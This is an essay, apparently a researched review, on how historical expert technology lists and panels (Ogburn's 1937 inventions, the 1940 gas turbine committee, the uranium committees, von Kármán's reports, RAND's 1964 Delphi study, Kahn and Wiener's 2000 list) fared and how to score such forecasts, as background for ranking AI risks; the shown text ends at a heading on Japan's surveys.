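# How expert technology challenge lists and priority panels have fared, and what that means for ranking AI risks

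## What expert priority lists are and how to judge them afterwards

An expert priority list is a published set of technologies, research problems or dangers that a group of specialists considers the most important of its time. Governments, scientific academies, charities and companies commission such lists, often from a blue-ribbon panel, a committee of people chosen for their eminence to advise on a question of public importance. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates modern technology forecasting to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime inventions for the US Army Air Forces. Specialists now rank the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way, and how far anyone should act on those rankings depends partly on how earlier lists turned out.

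The accuracy of long-range forecasts is surprisingly hard to establish. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and found little he could use. Many of the old forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong, and hardly any included a measure of how difficult the question had been.

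### Kinds of list

A challenge list names problems that deserve priority, often called grand challenges, in order to rally people and, openly, to raise money. *Grand Challenges in US science policy attempt policy innovation* (Hicks, 2016) traces the term in American science policy to a campaign for supercomputer funding that led to the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. When Bill Gates announced his foundation's Grand Challenges in Global Health in January 2003, he traced the idea back to the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set out around 1900. Hilbert never used the word "challenge", as Kaldewey (2017) points out in *The Grand Challenges Discourse*. Mathematicians can also tell when they have solved one of his problems, whereas climate change and energy security, which now appear on many challenge lists, have no such endpoint, and people stop working on them when time,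 money or patience runs out. Yet Kaldewey notes that advocates of grand challenges describe them as "ambitious but achievable" and ask for measurable targets. Anyone who scores such a list later has to decide what would have counted as achieving each item.

A roadmap sets technical targets, usually with dates, for a field, an industry or a country. Its main use is deciding what to fund and in what order. Planners can draw one up by backcasting, which means describing a future they want or fear, then working back to the present to identify the investments and breakthroughs that would have to come first.

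Delphi surveys are designed to make predictions. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed the method because in ordinary committees one forceful member can sway the others, and members drift towards agreement. In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers send back a summary, typically with the median answer, and ask whether anyone wants to change their answer. They repeat this until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. The method still pushes experts towards consensus, and the National Research Council reports a worry among researchers that it suppresses useful dissent.

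A horizon scan is meant to warn people, so its organisers search for weak early signs of developments or dangers that few have noticed. *Trouble on the horizon* (2024), a review of how ecologists anticipate invasive species, argues that researchers often misapply the term, and that surveys of priority issues are not horizon scans because they mostly collect ideas people already hold. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) found no standard guidance, at least in medicine, for reporting how scanners choose and rank their items.

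Real lists mix these purposes. In 1964 RAND asked a Delphi panel for breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, so each answer was both a wish and a prediction.

### Four tests for an old list

Judging an expert priority list afterwards means asking whether its items came about, whether they came about on time, what the list left out, and whether the list itself made any difference. A list can do well on any one of these questions and badly on the others, and much of the disagreement about expert foresight comes from people answering different questions.

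The realisation rate, the share of a list's items that later came about, does not measure how well the list predicted timing, which is a separate skill. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that expert forecasts had the most events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods such as trend-fitting were more accurate overall. It concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. The finding is only suggestive, because the experts may have chosen easier events, and Muehlhauser, who commissioned a follow-up from the same researchers, was not convinced by the chance baseline they used.

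An omission is a development that proved important and was not on the list. Finding omissions requires a second list, drawn up afterwards, of what turned out to matter. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, did something close to this for the National Horizon Scanning Centre, which warned Britain's health service about new medical technologies. They asked experts, three to five years after each prediction, which technologies had made an impact. The Centre had correctly flagged 71% of those that had, but only 14% of the technologies it flagged went on to matter. The 71% figure is fragile because its interval runs from 36% to 92%, about what one would get from catching five important technologies out of seven. And because the test covered the Centre's own predictions, a technology it never looked at presumably could not count as a miss. The many false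 alarms may be acceptable in a warning system, since each may take only a few hours of reading and a miss may do much more harm.

Influence, the difference a list made to what people funded or did, is the hardest of the four to measure. The National Research Council treats influence as the real measure of success, judging a forecast valuable if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast, and the available figures tend to mix influence with foresight. For example, Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, counted 338 technologies that Spain's horizon scan for medical technology identified between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the scan's main sources, 31% of the technologies had a full official assessment, and the scan had identified them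 three years before that assessment. The scan exists partly to feed those assessments, so it may have prompted some of them.

When a list is meant to influence what gets researched, a goal that nobody met can still have been a good priority. A research programme that costs 1 million dollars and has a one-in-ten chance of producing benefits worth 100 million will probably fail, but it is still well worth funding. Judging that choice requires knowing the stakes and the tractability of the problem (how much progress a given amount of effort would have produced), and neither can be worked out from the outcome alone.

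Warnings have the opposite difficulty, because a warning that people heed can look like a false alarm. Before 2000, many computers stored years as two digits, and specialists warned that systems would fail when 1999 rolled over to 2000. Little went wrong. A National Academies Press study of the US Air Force's preparations describes the work of governments, companies and professional bodies as very important to that outcome. But four weeks into the new year, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote that this self-congratulatory account had lost all credibility as midnight passed through Asia and Russia (Meadows 2000). Her argument suggests that a warning can be tested by comparing those who acted on it with those who did not. The comparison is imperfect, since countries that prepared less may also have relied less on computers, or have run software that somebody else had already repaired.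 Simpson and colleagues add a similar caution to their own figures, because an early warning system may reduce the impact it predicts.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a panel publishes a list of 20 items in 2000 and expects all of them by 2020. In 2020 a grader finds that 6 have fully come about, 8 have partly come about and 6 have not. The realisation rate is 30% if only full successes count, 70% if partial successes count too, and 50% if partial successes get half marks. All three rates are legitimate, but a press release would probably use the 70%.

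Now a separate group, which has not seen the list, names the 10 developments of those two decades that mattered most. The panel's list contains only 4 of them, so it missed 60% of the most important developments despite its "70% success rate".

Vague wording makes both results look better. Suppose the panel had replaced three of its six failures with items such as "computers will play a much larger part in medicine", which almost any future would make at least partly true. The generous realisation rate would rise to 17 out of 20, or 85%, without the panel having shown any more foresight. Vague wording can also hide omissions. A sympathetic grader could credit the item about medicine with, say, online patient records and the automated reading of scans, two developments that nobody on the panel had in mind. The list would then appear to contain 6 of the 10 instead of 4.

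Many real forecasts are similarly vague. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." It is unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Another 1964 forecast, of a central data store with "wide access", could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is specific enough to be proved wrong.

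### The Brier score

Even when predictions are precisely worded, judging them well also requires knowing how confident the panel was. A panel that gets half its predictions right has done respectably if it gave each a 50% chance, but badly if it gave each 90%. Predictions with stated probabilities are usually judged by the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For a single prediction, the score is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The score for a set of predictions is the average of their individual scores, and lower is better.

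Say a panel gives event A a 90% chance, B 70% and C 20%, and only A happens. The penalties are 0.01 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.04 for C, and the average is 0.18. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so the panel did better than uninformed guessing, though most of its penalty came from its confidence in B.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) calculates separate penalties for "rain" and "no rain" and adds them, so its score runs from 0 to 2. Halving it gives the modern scale for yes-or-no events. Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. In his example, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who knew only that frequency and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

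### Fair comparisons

Brier's 0.19 is meaningful only in comparison with his 0.42. A long-range list needs a similar comparison, and the simplest is "no change", the prediction that nothing on the list will happen. A second is simple extrapolation, which assumes that past trends or frequencies will continue. A third is a list, or a set of answers, from educated people who are not experts in the field.

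Simple rules such as predicting no change are harder to beat than they look. According to the online magazine Cato Unbound, the average expert in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of some 28,000 predictions by political experts did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock thinks reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and his later work reports better results for some of them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores answers to questions he asked in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years the answer was yes for 5 questions out of 42, so "no change" was right 88% of the time. Specialists in nuclear proliferation still clearly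 beat that rule at 10 and 25 years. They also beat non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). On changes to national borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists. The samples were small (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997), but the contrast suggests that how well experts forecast depends on the subject.

The same study shows why lists of rare dangers are hard to judge afterwards, because a single event can decide which experts score better. Proliferation specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the others did, so they scored better, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73.

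A list that selects from a pool of candidates should be compared with a random draw from that pool. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, tested a program that picks medical research topics before they grow. Of its 120 picks, 85 at least tripled their yearly volume of papers within three years and reached 100 papers a year. That is 47 times the 1.8 successes expected from random picks among all the topics he tracked, but only about three times the 26.7 expected from random picks within the program's own shortlist. Gracia rightly uses the second comparison. However, he built the program himself and knew the outcomes while developing it, so the sealed lists he plans to open in 2029 and 2030 will be better evidence. Each list has a fixed length of twenty, because a list that can grow will eventually contain a success.

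He applied the same test to the topics that eight research funders named most often in their grants. Between 20.8% and 35.8% of these topics grew fast enough to pass, compared with 22.3% expected by chance. His name-matching method may have put the grant texts at a disadvantage, and funders have good reasons to support subjects that are not about to grow quickly.

### The bias towards famous lists

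Very few organisations go back to check how their own lists turned out. Gracia found no public programme that does, though he overlooked Japan, where the organisers of the national technology surveys systematically score earlier rounds. Elsewhere, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Muehlhauser observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting cite a few old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics cite a few that failed badly. Lists also become famous for looking prescient or failing badly, while the dull, half-right ones are forgotten.

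Systematic grading helps, but graders can still disagree. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the programmer Dan Luu checked past predictions in detail and judged the record of futurists quite bad. Other graders, including Holden Karnofsky, judged it more favourably. It is sounder to choose which lists to score before looking at how they did. Historians can rarely do this fully, because nobody kept the evidence for the obscure lists.

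### Composition, incentives and framing

Three things about a panel are worth checking before its conclusions. The first is its composition, meaning who sits on it, how they got there and what they have at stake. The National Research Council asks for a balance of disciplines and viewpoints, and adds that some of the best experts don't have well-advertised credentials. Blue-ribbon panels can miss these experts because they choose members for such credentials.

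Proliferation specialists raised fewer false alarms than non-specialists in a study by Tetlock and colleagues. The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger because they have a career interest in the importance of their subject. When specialists put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. But these forecasters answered anonymously, and no funding depended on their answers. Panel members who publicly recommend more money for their own field stand to gain from their advice, and they face few consequences for a mistake if nobody plans to check their predictions.

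Framing covers the wording, thresholds, time horizon and categories that organisers use to ask a question. The time horizon alone can change an answer without changing anyone's beliefs. A risk of 1% a year, if each year is independent, compounds to 63% over a century, and people are poor at making that conversion. In Tetlock's study, most of the forecasters who gave a risk of 10% or more over five years raised it too little when he asked about 10 and 25 years. The same experts might therefore treat a danger as negligible when asked about one year but rank it near the top when asked about a century.

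## 1937 to 1945: government panels on inventions, jet engines and the atomic bomb

In July 1937, eight years before von Kármán's survey of wartime inventions, the US government published *Technological Trends and National Policy*. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) calls it the country's first exercise in technology forecasting. The sociologist William Ogburn directed the work for the National Resources Committee, a New Deal planning body. The report ran to 450,000 words, and according to Time's *Whither Technology?*, President Franklin Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise.

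### Thirteen inventions

Ogburn believed that societies suffer because their laws, towns and schools adapt slowly to new machines. In *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a 1937 newspaper article, he argued that highways were too narrow because nobody had foreseen what the car would do. His panel therefore chose 13 inventions that "may soon be widely used with resultant social influences or significance" and urged the government to study them at once. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) reprints the list but has "synthetic fiber", almost certainly a misprint, where the newspaper has synthetic rubber.

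"Soon" is vague, but Ogburn wrote elsewhere about the next generation, so 1965 seems a fair deadline. The grades below are based on whether Americans used each invention widely by then, with a visible effect on work or daily life, though some grades are open to argument.

| Invention | United States by about 1965 | Came about? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton picker | Harvested most of the crop | Yes |
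| Air conditioning | Common in offices and shops, spreading through homes | Yes |
| Plastics | In general use | Yes |
| Photoelectric cell | Common in doors and alarms, but replaced little routine labour | Partly |
| Cotton-like and wool-like fibres from cellulose | A large industry, though nylon and polyester were overtaking it | Yes |
| Synthetic rubber | Most of the rubber in use | Yes |
| Prefabricated houses | A minority of new homes | Partly |
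| Television | In more than 90% of homes | Yes |
| Facsimile transmission | Used by news agencies; most offices waited until the 1980s | Partly |
| Automobile trailers | Holidays, and cheap housing for a small share of families | Partly |
| Gasoline from coal | No commercial industry | No |
| Steep-flight aircraft | Helicopters mattered to armies and rescuers, rarely to travellers | Partly |
| Tray agriculture (crops grown in nutrient solution) | A few greenhouses | No |

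The realisation rate is 46% if only full successes count, 85% if partial successes count too, and 65% if each partial success counts as half. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions that Americans made in those decades and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Ogburn's panel was about average on the strict count and well above average on the generous one, although Wise may have used a different standard for success. Wise also found that technical expertise gave forecasters at most a slight advantage, and that expertise in the particular subject gave them none.

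He also found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and Ogburn cared most about effects. Ogburn's panel asked whether the cotton picker would send a flood of surplus Southern workers into northern and western cities. Millions of Black Southerners did move over the next three decades, but many left for wartime factory jobs before the machines arrived in large numbers. The panel's forecast for air conditioning was hard to get wrong but not very useful, because it said that cooling "may or may not" affect southern cities and draw factories to warmer regions within a generation.

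### What the panel left out

None of the 13 items is nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics, the jet engine or the electronic computer. The physicist Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, read a 1937 report to Roosevelt that must be this one. He told his audience in *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences* (Townes 1993) that the experts had been right about plant breeding and synthetic rubber but had missed "all the important new and most exciting things". He overstated the case slightly, because he counted genetic engineering among the omissions of the following 25 years, and it arrived only in the 1970s.

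Ogburn's method explains the hits and most of the misses. His panel studied 19 inventions that had been voted the most useful of 1888 to 1913. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use, 14 more before commercial success, and another 12 before important use, for a total of 50 years. At that rate, an invention that would matter greatly in 1960 should have had a working model by about 1910. According to Godin, Ogburn concluded that most of the inventions that would shape the next generation already existed, so a forecaster could select the influential ones instead of guessing at unknown ones. He trusted a forecast more when several inventions pushed society in the same direction.

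This works well for inventions such as television and synthetic rubber, which engineers had already demonstrated by 1937 and which mainly needed money and time. It could not have identified nuclear energy or the electronic computer, because Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not discover uranium fission until December 1938 and nobody had yet built an electronic computer. Radar existed, but the armed forces of several countries were keeping it secret. Even civilian research could be hard to see. Townes was a student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) when von Kármán was sponsoring rocket research there. He recalled that the students had orders not to talk about it because rockets sounded like science fiction.

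The omission of penicillin and the jet engine from Ogburn's list is harder to excuse. Alexander Fleming had published on penicillin in 1929, and the British engineer Frank Whittle ran his first jet engine in April 1937, three months before the list came out. A survey of existing inventions should in principle have found penicillin at least. But someone still has to judge which laboratory discoveries will become practical, and in 1937 nobody could purify penicillin in useful amounts.

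The panel's figure for the delay was also a peacetime average that covered only successful inventions. War made the delay much shorter. Penicillin went from Fleming's paper to mass production in about 15 years, and fission went from discovery to a bomb in less than seven.

Some of the criticism arises because Townes judged the experts as though they had promised to name the most important technologies of the next quarter-century, when their 13 items answered a narrower question about what would soon be in wide use. They did respectably on that question, but the panel's influence was more limited. It wanted a permanent planning board, and Roosevelt obtained something like one in 1939, but Congress abolished the board in 1943, and television reached American homes without its help.

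### The gas turbine committee of 1940

Whittle (1945) recalled that officials had already rejected his engine proposal because they thought the practical difficulties of a gas turbine were too great, and that he had no success with the firms he approached in 1930. Ten years later an American panel reached the same conclusion and gave figures to support it.

In 1938 a naval officer, Warren Noble, sent the US Navy a very enthusiastic report on the gas turbines that Swiss firms were developing for power stations and locomotives. The Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences whether such engines could drive warships, and the Academy appointed that distinguished panel to answer: the physicist Robert Millikan, who had a Nobel Prize; Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors; Max Mason, a former president of the Rockefeller Foundation; the mechanical engineers Lionel Marks of Harvard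 and A. G. Christie of Johns Hopkins; and von Kármán. After almost two years they recommended that the Navy start a gas turbine programme, which was sound advice on the question the Navy had asked.

In the same report, dated June 1940, the committee also dismissed the gas turbine for aircraft. Aircraft piston engines weighed about 1.1 pounds per horsepower. The committee thought a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower, roughly twelve times as much, and that no turbine built with existing materials could come close to the piston engine's figure.

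The members based their estimate on the turbines they knew, which were heavy industrial plants that turned a shaft. The owner of a power station has little reason to save weight, so those machines were a poor guide to how light a turbine could be. A jet engine is also simpler, because its turbine only has to drive its own compressor. The exhaust provides the thrust, so the engine needs no propeller or gearbox.

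Germany had already flown a jet aircraft in secret by the time the committee reported. The Heinkel He 178, with an engine by Hans von Ohain, flew on 27 August 1939. Britain's Gloster E.28/39, with Whittle's engine, followed on 15 May 1941. A rough calculation shows how far off the committee was. One pound of thrust is equivalent to one horsepower at 375 miles an hour, so the Gloster engine's thrust of about 860 pounds was worth some 750 horsepower near the aircraft's top speed of about 340 miles an hour. The whole aircraft, with fuel and pilot, weighed about 3,700 pounds, or about 5 pounds per horsepower. The committee's minimum for the engine alone was 13.

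It is less clear that the mistake did much damage. The United States was late with jets, but the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Early Gas Turbines* (2012) gives another reason, the Army's decision to keep its main engine makers away from turbines because they were busy with war production. Lockheed and Northrop designed their own turbines anyway. In 1941 General Henry Arnold, head of the Army's air forces, saw Whittle's engine in England and arranged for General Electric to build a version. An American jet flew in October 1942.

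### Two committees on uranium

The British physicists who considered an atomic bomb in 1940 also had to estimate a weight, the critical mass, which is the smallest amount of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. A uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei, but in a small lump too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin had put the critical mass of ordinary uranium oxide at about 40 tonnes, far too heavy for any aircraft.

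Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, asked about a different material. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the lighter form, uranium-235, which splits most readily. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, worked out what would happen with a lump of nothing else. Their estimate takes three steps:

- A neutron's average path before it hits a nucleus is 1/(nσ), where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the target area that each nucleus presents. With a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre and a guessed σ of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, the path is 2.6 centimetres.
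- If each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, the critical radius is 0.8 times that path, or 2.1 centimetres.
- A sphere of that radius has a mass of about 600 grams.

They suggested a bomb of about one kilogram. This was far too low because they had set the cross-section several times too high. Critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, so halving the cross-section raises the mass eightfold. Later measurements put the critical mass of a bare sphere at about 50 kilograms, some eighty times their estimate of the critical mass. Their main conclusion survived because an aircraft can carry 50 kilograms almost as easily as one, although producing enough uranium-235 became much harder. By contrast, an error of about tenfold in the gas turbine committee's weight estimate was enough to reverse its answer.

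Britain set up the MAUD Committee (a code name) to examine the idea. Ptak (2008) lists its members as George Thomson (chair), Marcus Oliphant, Patrick Blackett, James Chadwick, Philip Moon and John Cockcroft. Nearly all were leading nuclear physicists, and several ran laboratories that could test the estimates directly. Frisch and Peierls, whose memorandum had led to the committee's creation, were at first excluded from it because they were enemy aliens. The committee first met on 10 April 1940 and approved its reports on 15 July 1941.

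The committee's members wrote that they had begun with more scepticism than belief. They had since raised their estimate of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb to 25 pounds, about 11 kilograms, and now judged the weapon feasible. They expected the material for the first bomb to be ready by the end of 1943, from a plant costing about 5 million pounds. The first test of an atomic bomb came in July 1945, and the American project cost about 2 billion dollars. The committee was right that a bomb could be built, but its date was about a year and a half too early and its cost estimate was far too low.

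The US Uranium Committee had started sooner, in October 1939, under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Its first members were Briggs and two weapons officers, one each from the Army and Navy. It concentrated on whether natural uranium could sustain a slow chain reaction, which might drive a submarine, and this took a long time to settle. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, quotes a verdict that the experiments of spring 1940 left a chain reaction not definitely proven and "still further from being definitely disproven". In June 1940 the scientists recommended measuring nuclear constants and building test lattices of uranium and carbon. By February 1941 they had mostly done the measuring.

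Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, then asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, which the physicist Arthur Compton led. Compton's first report, *Report of the Uranium Committee* (1941), covered the "possible military aspects of atomic fission", including power sources and radioactive poisons as well as bombs. The second, dated 11 July, disappointed Bush. A few days later he received a draft of the MAUD report, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The stated purpose of the third report, of 6 November (National Academy of Sciences, 1941), was to consider an explosive reaction in uranium-235, and the committee now warned that weapons based on it might dominate warfare within a few years.

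The narrower question helped, but other things had changed too. Compton's committee had gained chemists and engineers, and it had the British results to work from. Incentives also differed, because Britain was being bombed and feared a German atomic bomb, while the United States was still at peace. Even good findings needed someone to argue for them. Briggs received MAUD papers and locked them in his safe, as Oliphant discovered when he flew over in August 1941 to ask why nobody had replied.

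### Toward New Horizons

Von Kármán's next panel had a sponsor, Arnold, who could act on its advice. Arnold recruited him in late 1944 and told the scientists to think twenty years ahead. In his memoir, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Arnold wrote that the subjects he wanted covered included supersonic aircraft, uncrewed aircraft, better bombs, communications, weather and atomic energy, and that he did not mind when the report arrived. The group toured laboratories in Germany and other countries in the spring and summer of 1945. It produced a preliminary report, *Where We Stand*, in August and *Toward New Horizons* in December. The members worked by discussion under a famous chairman. RAND later tried to correct the weaknesses of this arrangement with the Delphi survey.

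*Where We Stand* set out eight expectations. Five had come about by 1965 on a fairly generous reading:

- aircraft that fly faster than sound (1947);
- unmanned weapons with a range of several thousand miles (in American service from 1959);
- small amounts of explosive that can destroy several square miles;
- flying and finding targets regardless of weather;
- airborne forces that strike at great distances and receive their supplies by air.

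Two more predictions came partly true. Homing missiles became a serious defence against aircraft, but never the perfected one that von Kármán expected, and radio links between commanders and pilots improved but did not become perfect. The eighth prediction, that only extremely fast aircraft or missiles would get through such defences, was wrong because bombers could also get through by flying low. None of the eight concerned electronic computing or satellites.

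That is a better record than Ogburn's, but the panel had an easier task. By the time von Kármán finished the preliminary report, atomic bombs had destroyed two Japanese cities and Germany had fired V-2 rockets at London. The U.S. Air Force edition includes illustrations of German supersonic wind tunnels and of how swept-back wings affect shock waves. Von Kármán was following existing inventions, much as Ogburn had, but he also had access to secret ones.

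He also asked for things a government could simply decide to provide: supersonic wind tunnels, a new centre for testing engines and aircraft, steady spending on research, and a permanent board of scientific advisers. The board began work in 1946 and the test centre opened in Tennessee in 1951. Arnold's backing got this started, but he retired in 1946, and postwar budget cuts slowed progress until the Korean War. Daso, a historian of the two men's partnership, credits later Air Force leaders with supporting the proposals and making them permanent. He also thinks luck often mattered more than superior planning.

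The Soviet Union offers a rough test of how much Arnold's power as sponsor explains the record of *Toward New Horizons*, because he controlled no budget there. Soviet engineers built supersonic fighters within a few years of the Americans and tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, more than a year before an American one flew its full range. The two cases are not independent, because the countries were racing each other and both had taken German rockets and engineers. Still, the weapons would probably have been built without *Toward New Horizons*. The Tennessee test centre and the advisory board are better evidence of its influence.

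## From 1964: long-range forecasts by survey in the United States and Japan

General Arnold, who commissioned von Kármán's panel, also helped start RAND in 1945. A few years later two of its researchers, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, tried consulting experts without letting them meet. They gave seven specialists five questionnaires, with extra information in between, on how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. By the end the highest answer was only about twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the experts had converged on the right number.

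Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) applied the method to the next fifty years. They wanted to avoid the usual pressures of a committee and people's reluctance to abandon an opinion they have voiced in public. They also pointed out that governments were already planning schools, cities and weapons decades ahead based on guesses, so even slightly better guesses would be useful.

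### Four questionnaires

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Their six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 members replied each time. Of the 82 respondents, 42 worked for RAND or advised it, and only six were European.

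The science panel shows how the rounds worked:

- In the first questionnaire, members named inventions and breakthroughs that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer merged the replies into 49 items.
- In the second, each member gave the probability that an item would come about in each of several periods. From this the organisers worked out the year by which that member gave the item an even chance. They then took the median of those years, and the range that held the middle half of them.
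- In the third, the organisers announced a consensus on 10 items and invited objections. They picked 17 of the other 39 to pursue, reworded some of them, and asked members with unusually early or late dates to explain themselves.
- In the fourth, members saw the majority's view beside the dissenters' reasons and gave a final date.

The forecast dates for two of the disputed items changed as follows, with the median first and the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

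| Item | Second questionnaire | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical correction of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The median answer on personality drugs moved 67 years and the range shrank, but the question and the panel's membership also changed. By the end, the question concerned "widespread and socially widely accepted" use of non-narcotic drugs other than alcohol. Gordon and Helmer declined to say how much of the narrowing came from the feedback. Dissenters had argued that research had barely begun and that the public would react badly, but the median still moved 17 years earlier.

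Agreement could also hide a badly defined question. One of the ten items that needed no further discussion was "reliable weather forecasts", which Muehlhauser later found too vague to grade.

### How the 1964 forecasts turned out

Gordon and Helmer used the panels' dates to describe the world in 1984 and 2000. Their 1984 forecast included common organ transplants and a worldwide network of communication satellites, both of which more or less existed by then. It also included a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, neither of which had happened. Their forecast for 2000 included a crewed landing on Mars, fusion power, general immunisation against bacterial and viral disease, and a universal language arising from automated communication, none of which had happened by then.

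The space specialists had been especially confident. Their answers for the next 15 years fell within remarkably narrow ranges, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the space programme's firm timetable. That timetable was a reasonable basis for predicting a Moon landing, but it depended on NASA's budget, which Congress cut once Americans had reached the Moon.

The forecast for hereditary defects was very good. In 2000, the panel's median year, French doctors reported that gene therapy had corrected an inherited immune deficiency in children. The dissenters had expected a much later date, or none, because they thought doctors would have to treat the embryo in the womb. The French team instead treated bone marrow cells from the children.

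Population is one of the few subjects on which the experts can be compared with a simple rule. The panel expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, would have taken the 1963 population of 3.1 billion to about 6.5 billion in 2000, an error of 0.4 billion compared with the panel's 1 billion. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the experts' forecasts were well below the trend, and wondered whether the experts would have stayed so optimistic after another round or two.

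The panel's median estimate of the chance of another major war was 10% within ten years and about 20% within 25. None broke out, but that was the likely outcome whether those estimates were right or the true risk was far lower. The panel's ranking of 42 proposed remedies by desirability is more revealing. It put a build-up of Western conventional forces and more secure command systems near the top, and unilateral steps towards disarmament at the bottom. A panel drawn largely from a defence research institute might be expected to rank them that way, whether or not the ranking was right.

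The only published check of the probabilities is encouraging but limited. Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, reported that Robert Ament at the Institute for the Future had surveyed earlier Delphi forecasts and found that about 60% of the events given a 60% chance of happening by the time of his survey had happened. Helmer was defending his own method, and Ament published in 1970, long before the bolder forecasts fell due. A panel with very little foresight could also achieve this match by giving every event a 60% chance, if 60% of them happened.

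### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, who had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". The list included home computers and pocket telephones, but also short-term human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

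Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists grade all 100. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely, a poor result for a list labelled "very likely". They marked about 80% correct in computers and communication, but no more than 50% in any other field.

Albright's explanation is that computing had sustained trends, above all Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Hibernation had no comparable trend. Doubling every two years multiplies the transistor count by about 90,000 over 33 years, and even a forecaster who guessed a tenth of that would have predicted a computer in the home.

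Albright's explanation is plausible, but to use it in advance a forecaster has to know which trends will last. By 1967 aircraft speeds had also been rising for sixty years, and anyone who relied on that trend would have expected most passengers to cross the Atlantic faster than sound by 2000.

Other studies support the pattern. In a 2013 comparison, Fye and colleagues found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. They also tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, but the researchers could not explain why from their data. Predicted events happened late about as often as early, so adding a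 few years to every date would not have helped.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a more favourable verdict in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018). They had experts grade forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, and overall accuracy was quite high. Again, forecasts about gathering and processing information did significantly better than those about physical effects. Military forecasts have an advantage over those in *The Year 2000*, though, because armies pay for much of the technology that military writers predict. A forecast that persuades a general may therefore help to bring itself about.

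### Japan's surveys since 1971

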